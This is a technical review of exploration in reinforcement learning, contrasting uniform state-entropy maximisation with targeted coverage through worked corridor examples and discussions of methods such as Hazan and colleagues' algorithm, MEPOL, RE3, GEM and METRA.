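# Uniform or targeted exploration in reinforcement learning: when maximising state entropy is the wrong goal

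## Exploration without a known task: states, policies and entropy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent usually knows little about its environment at the start, so it has to explore by trying actions of uncertain value to find out which are worth taking. Most research treats exploration as a means to one given task, but a smaller body of work asks how an agent should explore before it has a task. One answer is to visit all situations as evenly as possible. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) expressed this as a mathematical objective in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. The competing answer is that the agent should spend more time in some situations than in others, even before anyone has named the task. One small example can introduce most of the vocabulary that both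 approaches share.

### A corridor with a distant reward

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of sixteen cells, numbered 0 to 15 from left to right. It starts in cell 0 and at every step moves one cell left or right, staying where it is if it walks into an end wall. Entering cell 15 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns nothing. Each cell is a state, meaning a full description of the agent's situation, and the two moves are its actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be fixed ("always go right") or random ("toss a coin"), and it may depend only on the current state or also on what happened earlier. An episode is one run, which here ends when the agent enters cell 15 or runs out of steps.

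The agent usually aims to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a detour slightly reduces the reward's value. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and both actions would have a value of zero in every cell except 14.

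The corridor has a sparse reward. Only one of the thirty combinations of cell and action that can occur before the episode ends gives a reward. Until the agent reaches cell 15, it has no evidence that right is better than left. A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes itself and adds to the task's reward. One example is a bonus for an action it has seldom tried in the current state.

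Sometimes the agent must explore without any task reward. For this case, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split learning into two phases. In the first, the agent moves through the environment and records states, actions and transitions. In the second, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have picked, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records without taking another step. In the corridor, the reward might be in cell 15 or cell 7, and the same records must work for both. This is useful in practice because engineers often revise a reward function many times before the agent behaves as they want, and collecting new data for every revision is wasteful.

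### The state distribution and its entropy

How well a policy explores depends on where it spends its time. The state distribution is the share of time steps that a policy spends in each state; many papers call it the occupancy or visitation distribution. Shorten the corridor to four cells, and suppose that the agent walks into the left wall six times and then goes right three times. Its ten recorded positions are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, so the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. When the policy or the environment is random, one averages over all the episodes that could occur. For an episode of T steps, Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, write

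d(s) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s),

where sₜ is the state at step t. Hazan and colleagues use a discounted version in which step t has a weight proportional to γ to the power t, so that early steps count for more. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, use the long-run shares of an agent that never stops.

An agent that starts in the middle of a corridor, and goes left in half of its episodes and right in the other half, may have an even state distribution on average although no single episode covers more than half of the cells. For an agent that gets only a few episodes, Zamboni and colleagues therefore also score the distribution of states actually recorded in those episodes.

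Shannon entropy turns the evenness of a distribution into one number:

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d(s),

where a state with share zero contributes nothing. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Four equal shares of 0.25 give ln 4 = 1.386 nats, the most that four states allow. The shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.250 + 0.691, or about 0.940 nats. An agent that never leaves its cell scores zero. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more tangible figure: 0.940 nats is the entropy of an agent that divides its time evenly among about 2.6 cells. The path 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 visits every cell twice and reaches the maximum.

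State entropy is the entropy of the state distribution. The distribution with the highest entropy corresponds to uniform coverage of the state space (*SUN*, 2026), but some environments make perfectly equal coverage impossible. Jin and colleagues describe a toy environment in which even the best policy reaches one state only once in a million attempts, so no policy can visit that state as often as its neighbours. Uniform coverage therefore means coverage as even as the environment allows.

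States can also be continuous, like the joint angles of a robot arm. To compute an entropy, the experimenter must then first decide what counts as the same state. *SEMDICE* (2025) divides a two-dimensional space into 51 by 51 bins and counts visits, so the maximum entropy is ln 2601, or 7.86 nats. The usual alternative to binning is a nearest-neighbour estimate, which infers how crowded a region is from the distance between a sample and its k-th closest neighbour.

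Two related quantities will come up again. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) ln [p(s)/q(s)].

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and its value depends on their order. It is 0.446 nats from the uneven shares above to the uniform distribution, and 0.430 in the other direction. The first figure is the maximum entropy, 1.386, minus the entropy of the shares, 0.940, so maximising state entropy is the same as minimising this divergence from uniform. Hazan and colleagues point out that their technique also works for a divergence from any distribution Q that the designer chooses. Putting half of Q's weight on cell 3, for example, would make the goal targeted coverage, in which the agent deliberately visits some states more than others.

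Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that X still has once Y is known. Put two agents in the four-cell corridor, each covering it evenly. If they always stand in the same cell, the position of one settles the position of the other, and the mutual information is 1.386 nats. If they move independently it is zero.

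### Why random actions do not give even coverage

Entropy has a second use in reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to confuse. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for controlling robots, also goes under the heading of maximum entropy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, have it maximise

Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ].

Here r is the task's reward, π(·|s) is the policy's distribution over actions in state s, and α sets the weight of the entropy term. This entropy is action entropy, the randomness of the agent's choice of action in a given state. The formula has no term for how evenly the agent visits the states.

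The corridor of sixteen cells shows how much action entropy and state entropy can differ. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has the highest possible action entropy in every cell, ln 2 or 0.693 nats. But its steps mostly cancel out, so it needs 240 steps on average to reach cell 15, compared with 15 for an agent that walks straight there. In a 30-step episode, it reaches cell 15 less than 1 percent of the time. If the episode continues for all 30 steps even when the agent reaches cell 15, the agent has about a 64 percent chance of finishing in the first five cells and a 4 percent chance of finishing in the last five. Even coverage would give each group 31 percent. Over thousands of uninterrupted steps the shares would level out, because this corridor is symmetric, but short episodes keep returning the agent to the start.

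Random exploration can take much longer in less forgiving environments. If every move to the left sent the agent back to cell 0, it would need fifteen moves to the right in a row, and coin-tossing would take 65,534 steps on average to produce them. Jin and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which a random walk can take exponential time to reach a rewarding corner.

An agent can also have zero action entropy and state entropy close to the maximum. If it remembers its direction, it can walk back and forth between the two walls without ever making a random choice.

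Islam, Ahmed and Precup (2019), in *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization*, conclude that exploring the action space does not imply exploring the state space. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference by training agents on a manipulation task and then placing an obstacle on the best path. Agents trained with action entropy typically randomised their behaviour along a single dominant route, so the obstacle could stop them completely. Agents trained with state entropy had learned more varied routes and often went around it.

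Action entropy is still useful. Haarnoja and colleagues observed better exploration and considerably faster learning with it, and it is a good way to keep a policy from settling too early on one behaviour. But an improvement in either action entropy or state entropy is weak evidence of an improvement in the other. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) makes claims only about the policy randomness of its method, ReMAC. It also reports state entropy, measured from 50,500 visited states per training run, and finds no consistent improvement over soft actor-critic.

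### Teams of agents

With several agents in the corridor, the joint state is the list of all their positions. There are 256 joint states for two agents and more than a million for five. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes a setting in which all agents share one team reward but each observes only part of the state. This is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. For example, one agent may observe only its own cell and the cells next to it, so its teammate's position can be hidden from it. Each agent chooses its actions from the history of its own observations, and the joint policy is the collection of these individual rules. Finding the best joint policy exactly is far harder than solving the single-agent problem with a visible state, and in the worst case the effort grows roughly doubly exponentially.

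The most common way to train such a team is centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use all available information, including every agent's observations and the true state. Once trained, each agent acts on its local observations alone. An intrinsic reward is only needed during training, so it can depend on what the whole team observes, even though no agent will have all that information when it acts later.

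Sparse rewards also become sparser when several agents must act together to get them. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, study tasks with a coupling factor, the number of agents that must act together before the team receives any reward. Suppose the corridor gives a reward only when two agents are in cell 15 at the same moment. After 30 random steps, the probability that a single agent is in that cell is about 0.4 percent, and the probability that two independent agents are both there is about one in 70,000.

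### Even visits or useful visits

The argument for visiting states evenly is that, if the reward could be anywhere, there is no reason to think that knowing little about one state would do more harm than knowing little about another. Adamczyk and Kamoski accordingly treat maximising long-run state entropy as a principled way to gather data when no external reward is available.

Opponents of maximising state entropy reply that an agent without a task still knows something, though they differ on what that is. Because some states take more visits to learn than others and an agent can take only a limited number of steps, *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) proposes shaping the visits towards a coverage goal set by the designer. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) argue that visiting varied states need not yield information.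 They construct an environment with three states and one unknown fact about how it works. One opening action would reveal the fact, but every policy that maximises state entropy instead picks a random state that reveals nothing and stays there. This small constructed example proves that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

Aydeniz and colleagues instead want a team to concentrate on joint states in which the agents' observations are strongly correlated, because they expect cooperation to be most useful there. This doesn't require knowing the particular reward, but it does assume something about the kind of task that will follow. A team that later had to split up and search separately would have practised the wrong behaviour. Much of the disagreement is about how much an agent may reasonably assume about a task it has not yet seen.

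## Maximising state entropy: the method and the case for it

An agent that maximises state entropy needs almost no assumptions about its future task. The designer decides what counts as a state and makes no guess about which states will matter. Hazan and colleagues write the goal as

max over π of H(d_π),

where d_π is the state distribution of policy π. This looks like an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with entropy in place of reward, but standard methods cannot solve it directly. They need a reward that stays fixed while the agent learns, and here a visit to a state is worth less the more often the policy already goes there. Hazan and colleagues get round this by solving a series of ordinary problems, each with its own fixed reward.

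### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm keeps a list of policies, each with a weight. At the start of an episode the agent draws one policy at random according to the weights and follows it to the end. The state distribution of this mixture is therefore the weighted average of its members' distributions. Starting from any single policy, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the state distribution d of the current mixture, for instance by running it and counting visits.
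2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the entropy at d, which is −ln d(s) − 1. This is the rate at which entropy changes as the share of state s grows, so rarely visited states earn the most.
3. Use any standard planning or learning method to find a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply all older weights by 1 − η.

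The reward in step 2 would be infinite for a state that the mixture never visits. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant σ inside the logarithm, so the reward becomes −ln(d(s) + σ) − d(s)/(d(s) + σ). The overall scheme is the conditional gradient method, also called Frank-Wolfe, a standard optimisation technique.

A corridor of three cells, numbered 0 to 2, shows how the method works. Each episode starts in cell 0 and has four recorded positions, so the agent makes three moves. Each move is left or right, and the agent stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Let σ be 0.01 and η be 0.5, though this η is far larger than anyone would use in practice. The first policy always goes left, so the agent never leaves cell 0.

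| | Rewards in cells 0, 1, 2 | Policy added | Shares of the mixture | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | always left | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | −1.00, 4.61, 4.61 | right, right, right | 0.625, 0.125, 0.250 | 0.900 |
| Round 2 | −0.53, 1.08, 0.39 | right, right, left | 0.438, 0.313, 0.250 | 1.072 |

In round 1 the two unvisited cells carry the same high reward, so the planner looks for a policy that spends as much time in them as possible. Going right three times puts three of the four positions there, as does turning back at the last step. In round 2, cell 1 has the smallest share and the highest reward, so the planner chooses the path 0, 1, 2, 1, which visits it twice. After two rounds the entropy is within 0.03 nats of the maximum, ln 3 = 1.099.

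A third round raises the entropy to 1.092, but a fourth lowers it to 1.045, because half the episodes now follow a new policy that never enters cell 2. Smaller weights prevent this overshoot. In the proof, each round closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to the optimum and adds an error proportional to η², so a small enough η brings the mixture arbitrarily close to the optimum.

The number of rounds depends on how smooth the objective is. If β limits how fast its gradient can change and B limits the gradient's size, then (10β/ε) ln(10B/ε) rounds are enough to come within ε of the best value, however many states there are. Entropy is not smooth near zero, and the correction with σ brings the number of states |S| back into the bound:

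T ≥ (400|S|/ε²) ln(10 ln|S|/ε).

For three states and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 564,000 rounds, although the example came within 0.1 of the maximum in two. The bound proves that the work grows only polynomially with the number of states, but it is little help in predicting how long a real run will take.

*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) derives nearly the same procedure from game theory. One player chooses a policy and the other fits a model of where the agent has been. If each player responds only to the other's latest move, the agent can oscillate. In a small grid, it alternated between the left and right halves until Lee and colleagues averaged over past policies. Adamczyk and Kamoski saw similar oscillations in 2026 when they recomputed the reward from each new policy's visits, and had to blend successive rewards to stop them.

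### Convex in distributions, not in policies

The guarantee depends on averaging state distributions. If an agent follows policy A in half of its episodes and policy B in the other half, its state distribution is exactly halfway between those of A and B. The reachable distributions therefore form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Entropy is concave, which means that its value at the midpoint of two distributions is at least the average of its values at the two ends. A concave function on a convex set has no local maximum below the global one, so an algorithm that keeps climbing ends up at the global maximum.

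Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not have this property. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a tree that has a root, two middle states and three leaves. The left middle state leads to leaf 1 or 2, and the right one to leaf 2 or 3. Policy A goes left with probability 2/3 and then picks either leaf with equal chance; when it goes right, it always continues to leaf 3. Policy B is its mirror image, and both policies reach each leaf a third of the time. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the leaves with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which lowers the entropy over the leaves from 1.099 to 1.082. A method that adjusts action probabilities directly, as most neural-network methods do, is therefore not guaranteed to find the best policy.

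If the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, one can find the best distribution by solving a convex programme instead of running the rounds. Its linear constraints require the agent to be in each state as often as it arrives there. The algorithm is meant for environments that are unknown or too large to write down. Its proof assumes that steps 1 and 3 succeed to within a small error, but no general method guarantees this for large state spaces.

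### Nearest neighbours in large state spaces

For continuous states such as joint angles, a nearest-neighbour estimate takes the place of counting visits. If the ball around sample i that just reaches its k-th closest neighbour has volume Vᵢ, then the density there is roughly k/(N·Vᵢ), where N is the number of samples. Averaging the negative logarithm gives

H ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ln(N·Vᵢ/k) + a constant that depends on k.

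The ball's volume grows as a power of its radius, so the estimate increases with the average logarithm of the distance to the k-th neighbour.

*Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2020) builds an algorithm called MEPOL on this formula. MEPOL records a batch of episodes and estimates the entropy of the states in it. It then reweights the same samples to predict how small changes to the policy would affect the entropy, and follows the gradient to increase it. MEPOL records a fresh batch once the new policy's state distribution has moved a set distance from the old one, because the predictions are then unreliable. It produces a single policy instead of a mixture.

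A simpler approach turns the distance into an intrinsic reward that any reinforcement learning algorithm can use. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, do this for agents that see only camera images. Their method, RE3, passes each image through a neural network that turns it into a short list of numbers, y. The reward is

r = ln(‖y − y′‖ + 1),

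where y′ is the k-th nearest neighbour of y among all the states recorded so far. A state whose neighbour lies at distance 0.1 earns 0.095, and one whose neighbour lies at distance 2 earns 1.10. Seo and colleagues set the network's weights at random and never train them, so the distance between two given images stays the same throughout. APT, an earlier method by Liu and Abbeel, trains its network while the agent explores and looks for neighbours only within a small random sample of the data. In all of these methods, "even" means even in whatever coordinates or features the distances use.

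Newer work tries to avoid the repeated test runs, or rollouts, needed to measure a policy's state distribution. Adamczyk and Kamoski's EVE computes the solution from the environment's transition matrix. It weights the matrix by a reward for rare visits, then finds the two leading eigenvectors, one for the forward direction in time and one for the backward direction. Their product gives the long-run share of visits to each state-action pair. Because the reward depends on these shares, EVE repeats a single update until the two are consistent. The published version works only for deterministic environments and needs a model of which states lead into each state and which states follow it.

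Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2024) aims instead to make an agent's successive states as weakly correlated as its body allows, so that the agent spreads through the state space like a diffusing particle. Most learning methods assume independent samples, but a body moves continuously, so each state it records resembles the one before. State entropy doesn't depend on the order of visits, so it can be high even when each position almost determines the next, as for an agent pacing between two walls. The method aims to reduce correlation between one agent's states at different times. It doesn't address correlation between several agents at the same time, so two robots could each diffuse freely and still always move side by side.

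### The worst-case argument

The main argument for even coverage has three premises: the goal may be any state, an adversary may choose the one for which the agent is least prepared, and the agent should make its worst outcome as good as possible. The agent should therefore visit all states equally often.

*Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) analyses a deterministic environment in which the agent earns a reward only if it is in an unknown goal state at the last step of an episode. The agent explores with a fixed policy until it first succeeds, then returns to the goal in every later episode. If ρ(g) is the probability that the exploring policy ends an episode in state g, the agent needs 1/ρ(g) episodes on average to find a goal there. Regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the goal from the start, grows with this number.

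An opponent who wants to maximise regret puts the goal in the state with the smallest ρ. With N states, the smallest probability is at most 1/N, so the worst case is at least N episodes on average, and only a uniform ρ achieves this minimum. For example, if an agent ends in three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it needs an average of 2, 3.3 or 5 episodes, depending on the goal. Uniform exploration needs an average of 3 for any goal. If the three goals are equally likely, uniform exploration also has the lower overall average, 3 episodes compared with 3.4.

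The proof is correct, but it concerns where episodes end. State entropy, as used by Hazan and colleagues and in MEPOL, measures how evenly the agent spreads its time across states. An agent can maximise it and still never end an episode in a particular state. For example, an agent in the three-cell corridor can follow the paths (0, 1, 2, 2), (0, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 2) with equal probability. It then spends exactly a third of its time in each cell, which is the maximum state entropy, but no episode ends in cell 0. If the task rewards being in cell 0 at the last step, this agent will never observe the reward.

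Lee and colleagues come closer to the usual meaning of state entropy by counting a goal as found if the agent passes through it at any time. The chance of passing through a state during an episode is at least the share of time the agent spends there, so one divided by that share is an upper limit on the expected number of episodes needed to find it. If all goals are equally likely, an even distribution minimises the average of this limit. But the limit can be far above the true number. An agent that always goes right in the three-cell corridor passes through every cell in every episode, so it finds any goal in one episode, although the limit for cells 0 and 1 is four. Its state entropy is 1.040 nats, and raising it to 1.099 would not speed up the search.

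### Are all goals plausible, and can the agent reach them?

The worst-case argument assumes that no goal can be ruled out, which is weaker than assuming that all goals are equally likely but still a strong premise. Suppose the designer of a sixteen-cell corridor knows that the goal is in one of the last four cells, and that the agent can choose where each episode ends. Uniform exploration of the whole corridor takes 16 episodes on average to find the goal, and uniform exploration of the four cells takes 4. The worst-case argument then supports covering those four cells evenly and ignoring the other twelve. Most combinations of a robot's joint angles and speeds are not goals that anyone would set, and some would damage the robot. Lee and colleagues suggest giving dangerous states a low target share whatever the task. If the designer knows how likely each goal is, uniform exploration is generally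 no longer the best choice on average.

The premise that the agent can reach every state equally often fails less obviously. Lemma 1 of Gupta and colleagues starts from a policy that ends uniformly in all states, but no such policy exists in Jin and colleagues' toy environment, with its one-in-a-million state. Under the worst-case criterion, the agent would have to spend almost every episode trying to reach that state, because only that state affects its worst outcome. An agent that maximises entropy would gain little from trying, since raising the state's share from zero to one in a million adds only about a hundred-thousandth of a nat. So when uniform coverage is impossible, maximising entropy and minimising worst-case regret are different goals. Hazan and colleagues mention an alternative objective, the divergence from the uniform distribution to d, which becomes infinite if the agent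 misses any state. They expect it to encourage even coverage more strongly, and they used it in their own experiments.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, offer a worst-case result that takes the limits of the environment into account. Their agent starts from a state distribution ρ, learns the reward, and shifts to a better distribution. It pays for the reward it still misses and also for the size of the shift, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence. They prove that the best start against the worst reward is the ρ that solves

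min over ρ, max over reachable p of D(p‖ρ).

Some methods learn a set of distinct skills by maximising the mutual information between skill and state. The average of these skills' state distributions is a kind of centre of what the agent can do, because its greatest divergence from any reachable distribution is as small as possible.

If an agent can stay in any state indefinitely, the centre is the uniform distribution. In the three-cell corridor, solving the formula instead gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for cells 0, 1 and 2. The greatest divergence is then ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats, compared with 1.099 nats when starting from the uniform distribution. Cell 0 has the largest share because every episode starts there. A reward can make it best to spend all four positions in cell 0, but no policy can spend more than half of its time in cell 2, so the agent needs less preparation for that end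 of the corridor. One weakness of the result, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent moves directly from one state distribution to another without having to discover which actions would take it there.

Many tasks also involve more than reaching a state, such as taking a particular route or avoiding something on the way. Gupta and colleagues extend their lemma to tasks that reward a single exact trajectory, for which the best exploration is uniform over trajectories. In a deterministic environment with episodes of fixed length, this means choosing every action uniformly at random. In the three-cell corridor, this gives shares of 0.594, 0.281 and 0.125 and a state entropy of only 0.926 nats. The most general form of the worst-case argument therefore leads to the same random behaviour that covers long corridors badly. Gupta and colleagues point out that these tasks are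 harder than ordinary ones and that their bound for ordinary rewards is loose. Still, the case for covering states evenly depends on tasks being mainly about reaching states.

Gupta and colleagues also assume that the agent remembers nothing about failed searches, but this matters less. An agent that crosses off the states it has already tried finds one of three goals in at most 3 episodes and in 2 on average, and it still visits every state equally often until it succeeds. Differences in difficulty between goals are harder to dismiss. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) deliberately avoids treating all goals alike by having an agent set its own practice goals and select them by how difficult they remain after it has had a chance to adapt.

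### Evidence from single agents

Experiments can test whether a method raises state entropy and whether higher entropy helps with later tasks. The results on raising entropy are good. Mutti and colleagues compared MEPOL with Hazan and colleagues' method and with random actions on three simulated bodies. They measured entropy by dividing a two-dimensional part of each state space into bins, as Hazan and colleagues had done.

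| State entropy | Car on a hill | Four-legged "ant" | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | 4.31 | 3.67 | 1.92 |
| Hazan and colleagues' method | 3.36 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Random actions | 1.98 | 1.86 | 0.84 |

After 20 million samples, the older algorithm was barely better than random actions on the two harder bodies, despite its guarantee, which assumes accurate estimates of the state distribution. Those are hard to get in many dimensions. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Mutti and colleagues measured a single batch of episodes, while Hazan and colleagues counted all the states their agent visited during training.

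Mutti and colleagues tested whether coverage helps with later learning by using the trained policies as starting points for seven tasks that give a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The tasks included reaching three goals in a grid, righting an overturned ant and getting a humanoid to stand up. Agents that started from a MEPOL policy learned quickly, and the ant could right itself before any further training. The tasks were extremely hard for five methods that started from scratch, including soft actor-critic and two that reward novelty or surprise.

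This is strong evidence that practising coverage beats not practising, but not that uniform coverage beats other kinds of practice, because none of the methods it was compared with had a reward-free phase. In two of the tasks, Mutti and colleagues also maximised entropy only over the agent's position, which the reward depended on. Policies trained on a broader set of features still worked in those tasks but learned more slowly. Episode length during practice also mattered. In a grid with four rooms, a policy trained on 200-step episodes covered the rooms poorly when it had more time.

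Lee and colleagues compared several kinds of practice by training a simulated robot arm without a task and then hiding a goal position for a block on the table. Their method's success rate was 20 percent higher than the next best method's, and it needed a quarter as many episodes to match a rival that rewards prediction errors. But the arm's target coverage was somewhat uneven, with little weight on states in which the block had fallen off the table and extra weight on those in which the gripper was near the block, so it already included some knowledge of the task. Mutti and colleagues later tried the same method in their own environments and could not get it to do clearly better than random actions.

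Seo and colleagues tested RE3 mainly as a bonus on top of a task's reward. On a running task with sparse rewards, an agent with the bonus reached an average return of 601.6, while the same algorithm without it failed. In a grid where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, agents with RE3 averaged 0.49 after 2.4 million steps. Agents with a bonus for prediction errors averaged 0.20, and those with a bonus based on a second random network achieved almost nothing. Each result comes from five runs, and in the grid they tuned the weight of every bonus separately. The results show that rewarding rare states helps an agent find a reward that exists from the start, which is easier than preparing for an unknown one.

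Their reward-free experiments are smaller. Over three runs, a one-legged hopper that had first practised for 500,000 steps without a reward learned to hop and to stand faster than one that had not. An agent that had practised for 100,000 steps in a large empty room, with no keys or doors, later learned the key-and-door task faster.

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark of Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared eight such methods by giving each the same reward-free practice before twelve control tasks. The methods made progress, but none solved the benchmark. In the ExORL study, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) kept the data recorded during exploration instead of the policy, added the task's rewards afterwards and trained new agents without further exploration. With such varied data, ordinary learning algorithms matched or beat ones designed for learning from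 fixed datasets. This supports collecting varied data before the task is known, which many exploration methods do, but it is weaker evidence for perfectly even coverage.

Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026) compared EVE with other methods on entropy alone. In a small grid where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, EVE came close to the highest possible entropy over states and actions. It got there in fewer iterations than Hazan and colleagues' algorithm and several rollout-based methods, averaged over five starting points. Adamczyk and Kamoski propose EVE as preparation for tasks with sparse rewards but did not train it on any later task.

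## Even over what? Coordinates, features and noise

State entropy in a continuous space depends on the choice of bins or distances. "Visit all states equally often" is not well defined until the designer has chosen which quantities describe a state and how to measure them, and different choices send the agent to different places.

### Speed or energy

A car's speed x, as a fraction of its top speed, runs from 0 to 1. Its kinetic energy, as a fraction of the maximum, is y = x². Each determines the other, so a designer could describe the state by either. Agent A spreads its time evenly over speeds, which gives its energies the density 1/(2√y), highest near zero. Agent B spreads its time evenly over energies, which gives its speeds the density 2x, highest near top speed.

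| | Agent A: even over speed | Agent B: even over energy |
|---|---|---|
| Time below a tenth of top speed | 10% | 1% |
| Time below half of top speed | 50% | 25% |
| Time above nine tenths of top speed | 10% | 19% |
| Entropy measured over speed | 0 | −0.193 |
| Entropy measured over energy | −0.307 | 0 |

For a continuous quantity, the entropy is an integral instead of a sum and can be negative. On a range of length 1 its maximum is 0, so each agent is perfect by its own measure and second-best by the other's. The general rule for a change of variable is

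h(y) = h(x) + E[ln |dy/dx|].

Converting miles to kilometres multiplies every value by the same factor, so it adds the same constant to every policy's state entropy and doesn't change their ranking. Squaring the values can change the ranking, because the slope of x² is 2x and the term added to the entropy therefore depends on where the agent goes.

Finite lists of states have a similar problem. Renaming the cells of a corridor doesn't affect the entropy. But if the designer splits one cell of the four-cell corridor in half and counts each half as a state, an agent that covers the states evenly spends 40 percent of its time in that cell instead of 25.

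### Entropy with a measure of similarity

One response is to write the choice into the definition of entropy. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Entropic Exploration*, use a similarity function k(s, s′), which is 1 for identical states and 0 for completely different ones. They define

H_k(d) = −Σₛ d(s) ln d_k(s), where d_k(s) = Σₛ′ d(s′) k(s, s′).

The quantity d_k(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s or in states like it. If k is 0 for every pair of different states, the formula reduces to Shannon entropy. Now suppose there are three rooms, two of them half alike (k = 0.5) and the third unlike either. The formula reaches its maximum when the agent spends 2/7 of its time in each of the similar rooms and 3/7 in the third, rather than a third in each.

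This entropy is hard to maximise directly, because it contains the logarithm of an average, and estimates of that from samples are biased. The algorithm of Guo and colleagues, GEM, adds a second function g and maximises

E[ln g(s)] − E[k(s, s′) g(s)] + 1,

where s and s′ are independent samples from the agent's visits. For any given policy, this is largest when g = 1/d_k, and its value is then exactly H_k. The policy and g can therefore climb the same objective together, without the alternating updates that can cause oscillation.

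The agent cannot learn the similarity function by maximising entropy alone. Guo and colleagues tried this on data with two peaks. Their method recovered both peaks with a fixed similarity function but gave a uniform distribution with a learned one, because the network had stretched the crowded regions and squeezed the empty ones until the data looked evenly spread. An agent could raise its score in the same way, by changing how similarity is measured without changing its behaviour.

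Their remedy, adjacency regularisation, penalises the network for placing consecutive states far apart. The entropy objective pushes unrelated states away from each other, so distance comes to reflect the number of steps between states. This assumes that the number of steps is a good guide to how different two states are. It also treats a one-way door much like a two-way one, because the penalty ignores which state came first.

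Even then, the agent's behaviour depends on the scale. In a gridworld with two rooms, Guo and colleagues varied the scale by changing how far apart the network placed neighbouring cells. With a fine scale, the agent visited each room almost evenly. With a medium scale, it favoured the edges, because cells in the middle counted as nearly the same place while opposite walls still counted as different. With a coarse scale, it had no incentive to leave a single path.

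### Fixed and learned encoders

Another response is to measure entropy in the output of an encoder, a neural network that turns each state into a code. RE3 uses an encoder with random weights, which assumes that the structure of an image network is enough to give similar states similar codes. Seo and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on simulated control tasks, with five runs each. Agents with the random encoder learned from fewer samples than agents whose encoders kept training, either to tell images apart or to infer the action between two images. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the fixed encoder, which keeps the measure of distance between states stable.

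The random encoder also did better than a fixed one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so stability cannot be the whole explanation. Seo and colleagues suggest that features learned from photographs are poorly suited to simulated robots. An encoder that makes some states easy to tell apart may make others hard to distinguish, and one cannot detect this from the entropy figure alone.

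### Distance in steps: METRA

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, give up on covering the full state space. A robot has practically endless combinations of joint angles and speeds, so an agent can keep finding new poses without ever leaving its starting point. METRA instead learns a function φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, and covers the space of those numbers. It requires

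‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever one step leads from s to s′.

Two states can therefore be no further apart in the compact space than the number of steps between them. At the start of each episode the agent draws a random direction z, and at every step it earns the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z. Over an episode these rewards add up to the distance travelled in direction z. METRA trains φ and the policy together, and the rewards are highest when φ's few numbers encode whatever takes longest to change. For a walking robot, that is its position on the floor rather than the pose of its legs.

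In the sixteen-cell corridor, φ can be the cell number. An agent with z = +1 then earns a reward of 1 for every step to the right. Once it reaches cell 15, it gains nothing by leaving, so it may spend most of a long episode there. "Coverage" in METRA means getting far in every direction rather than dividing time evenly, even in the compact space.

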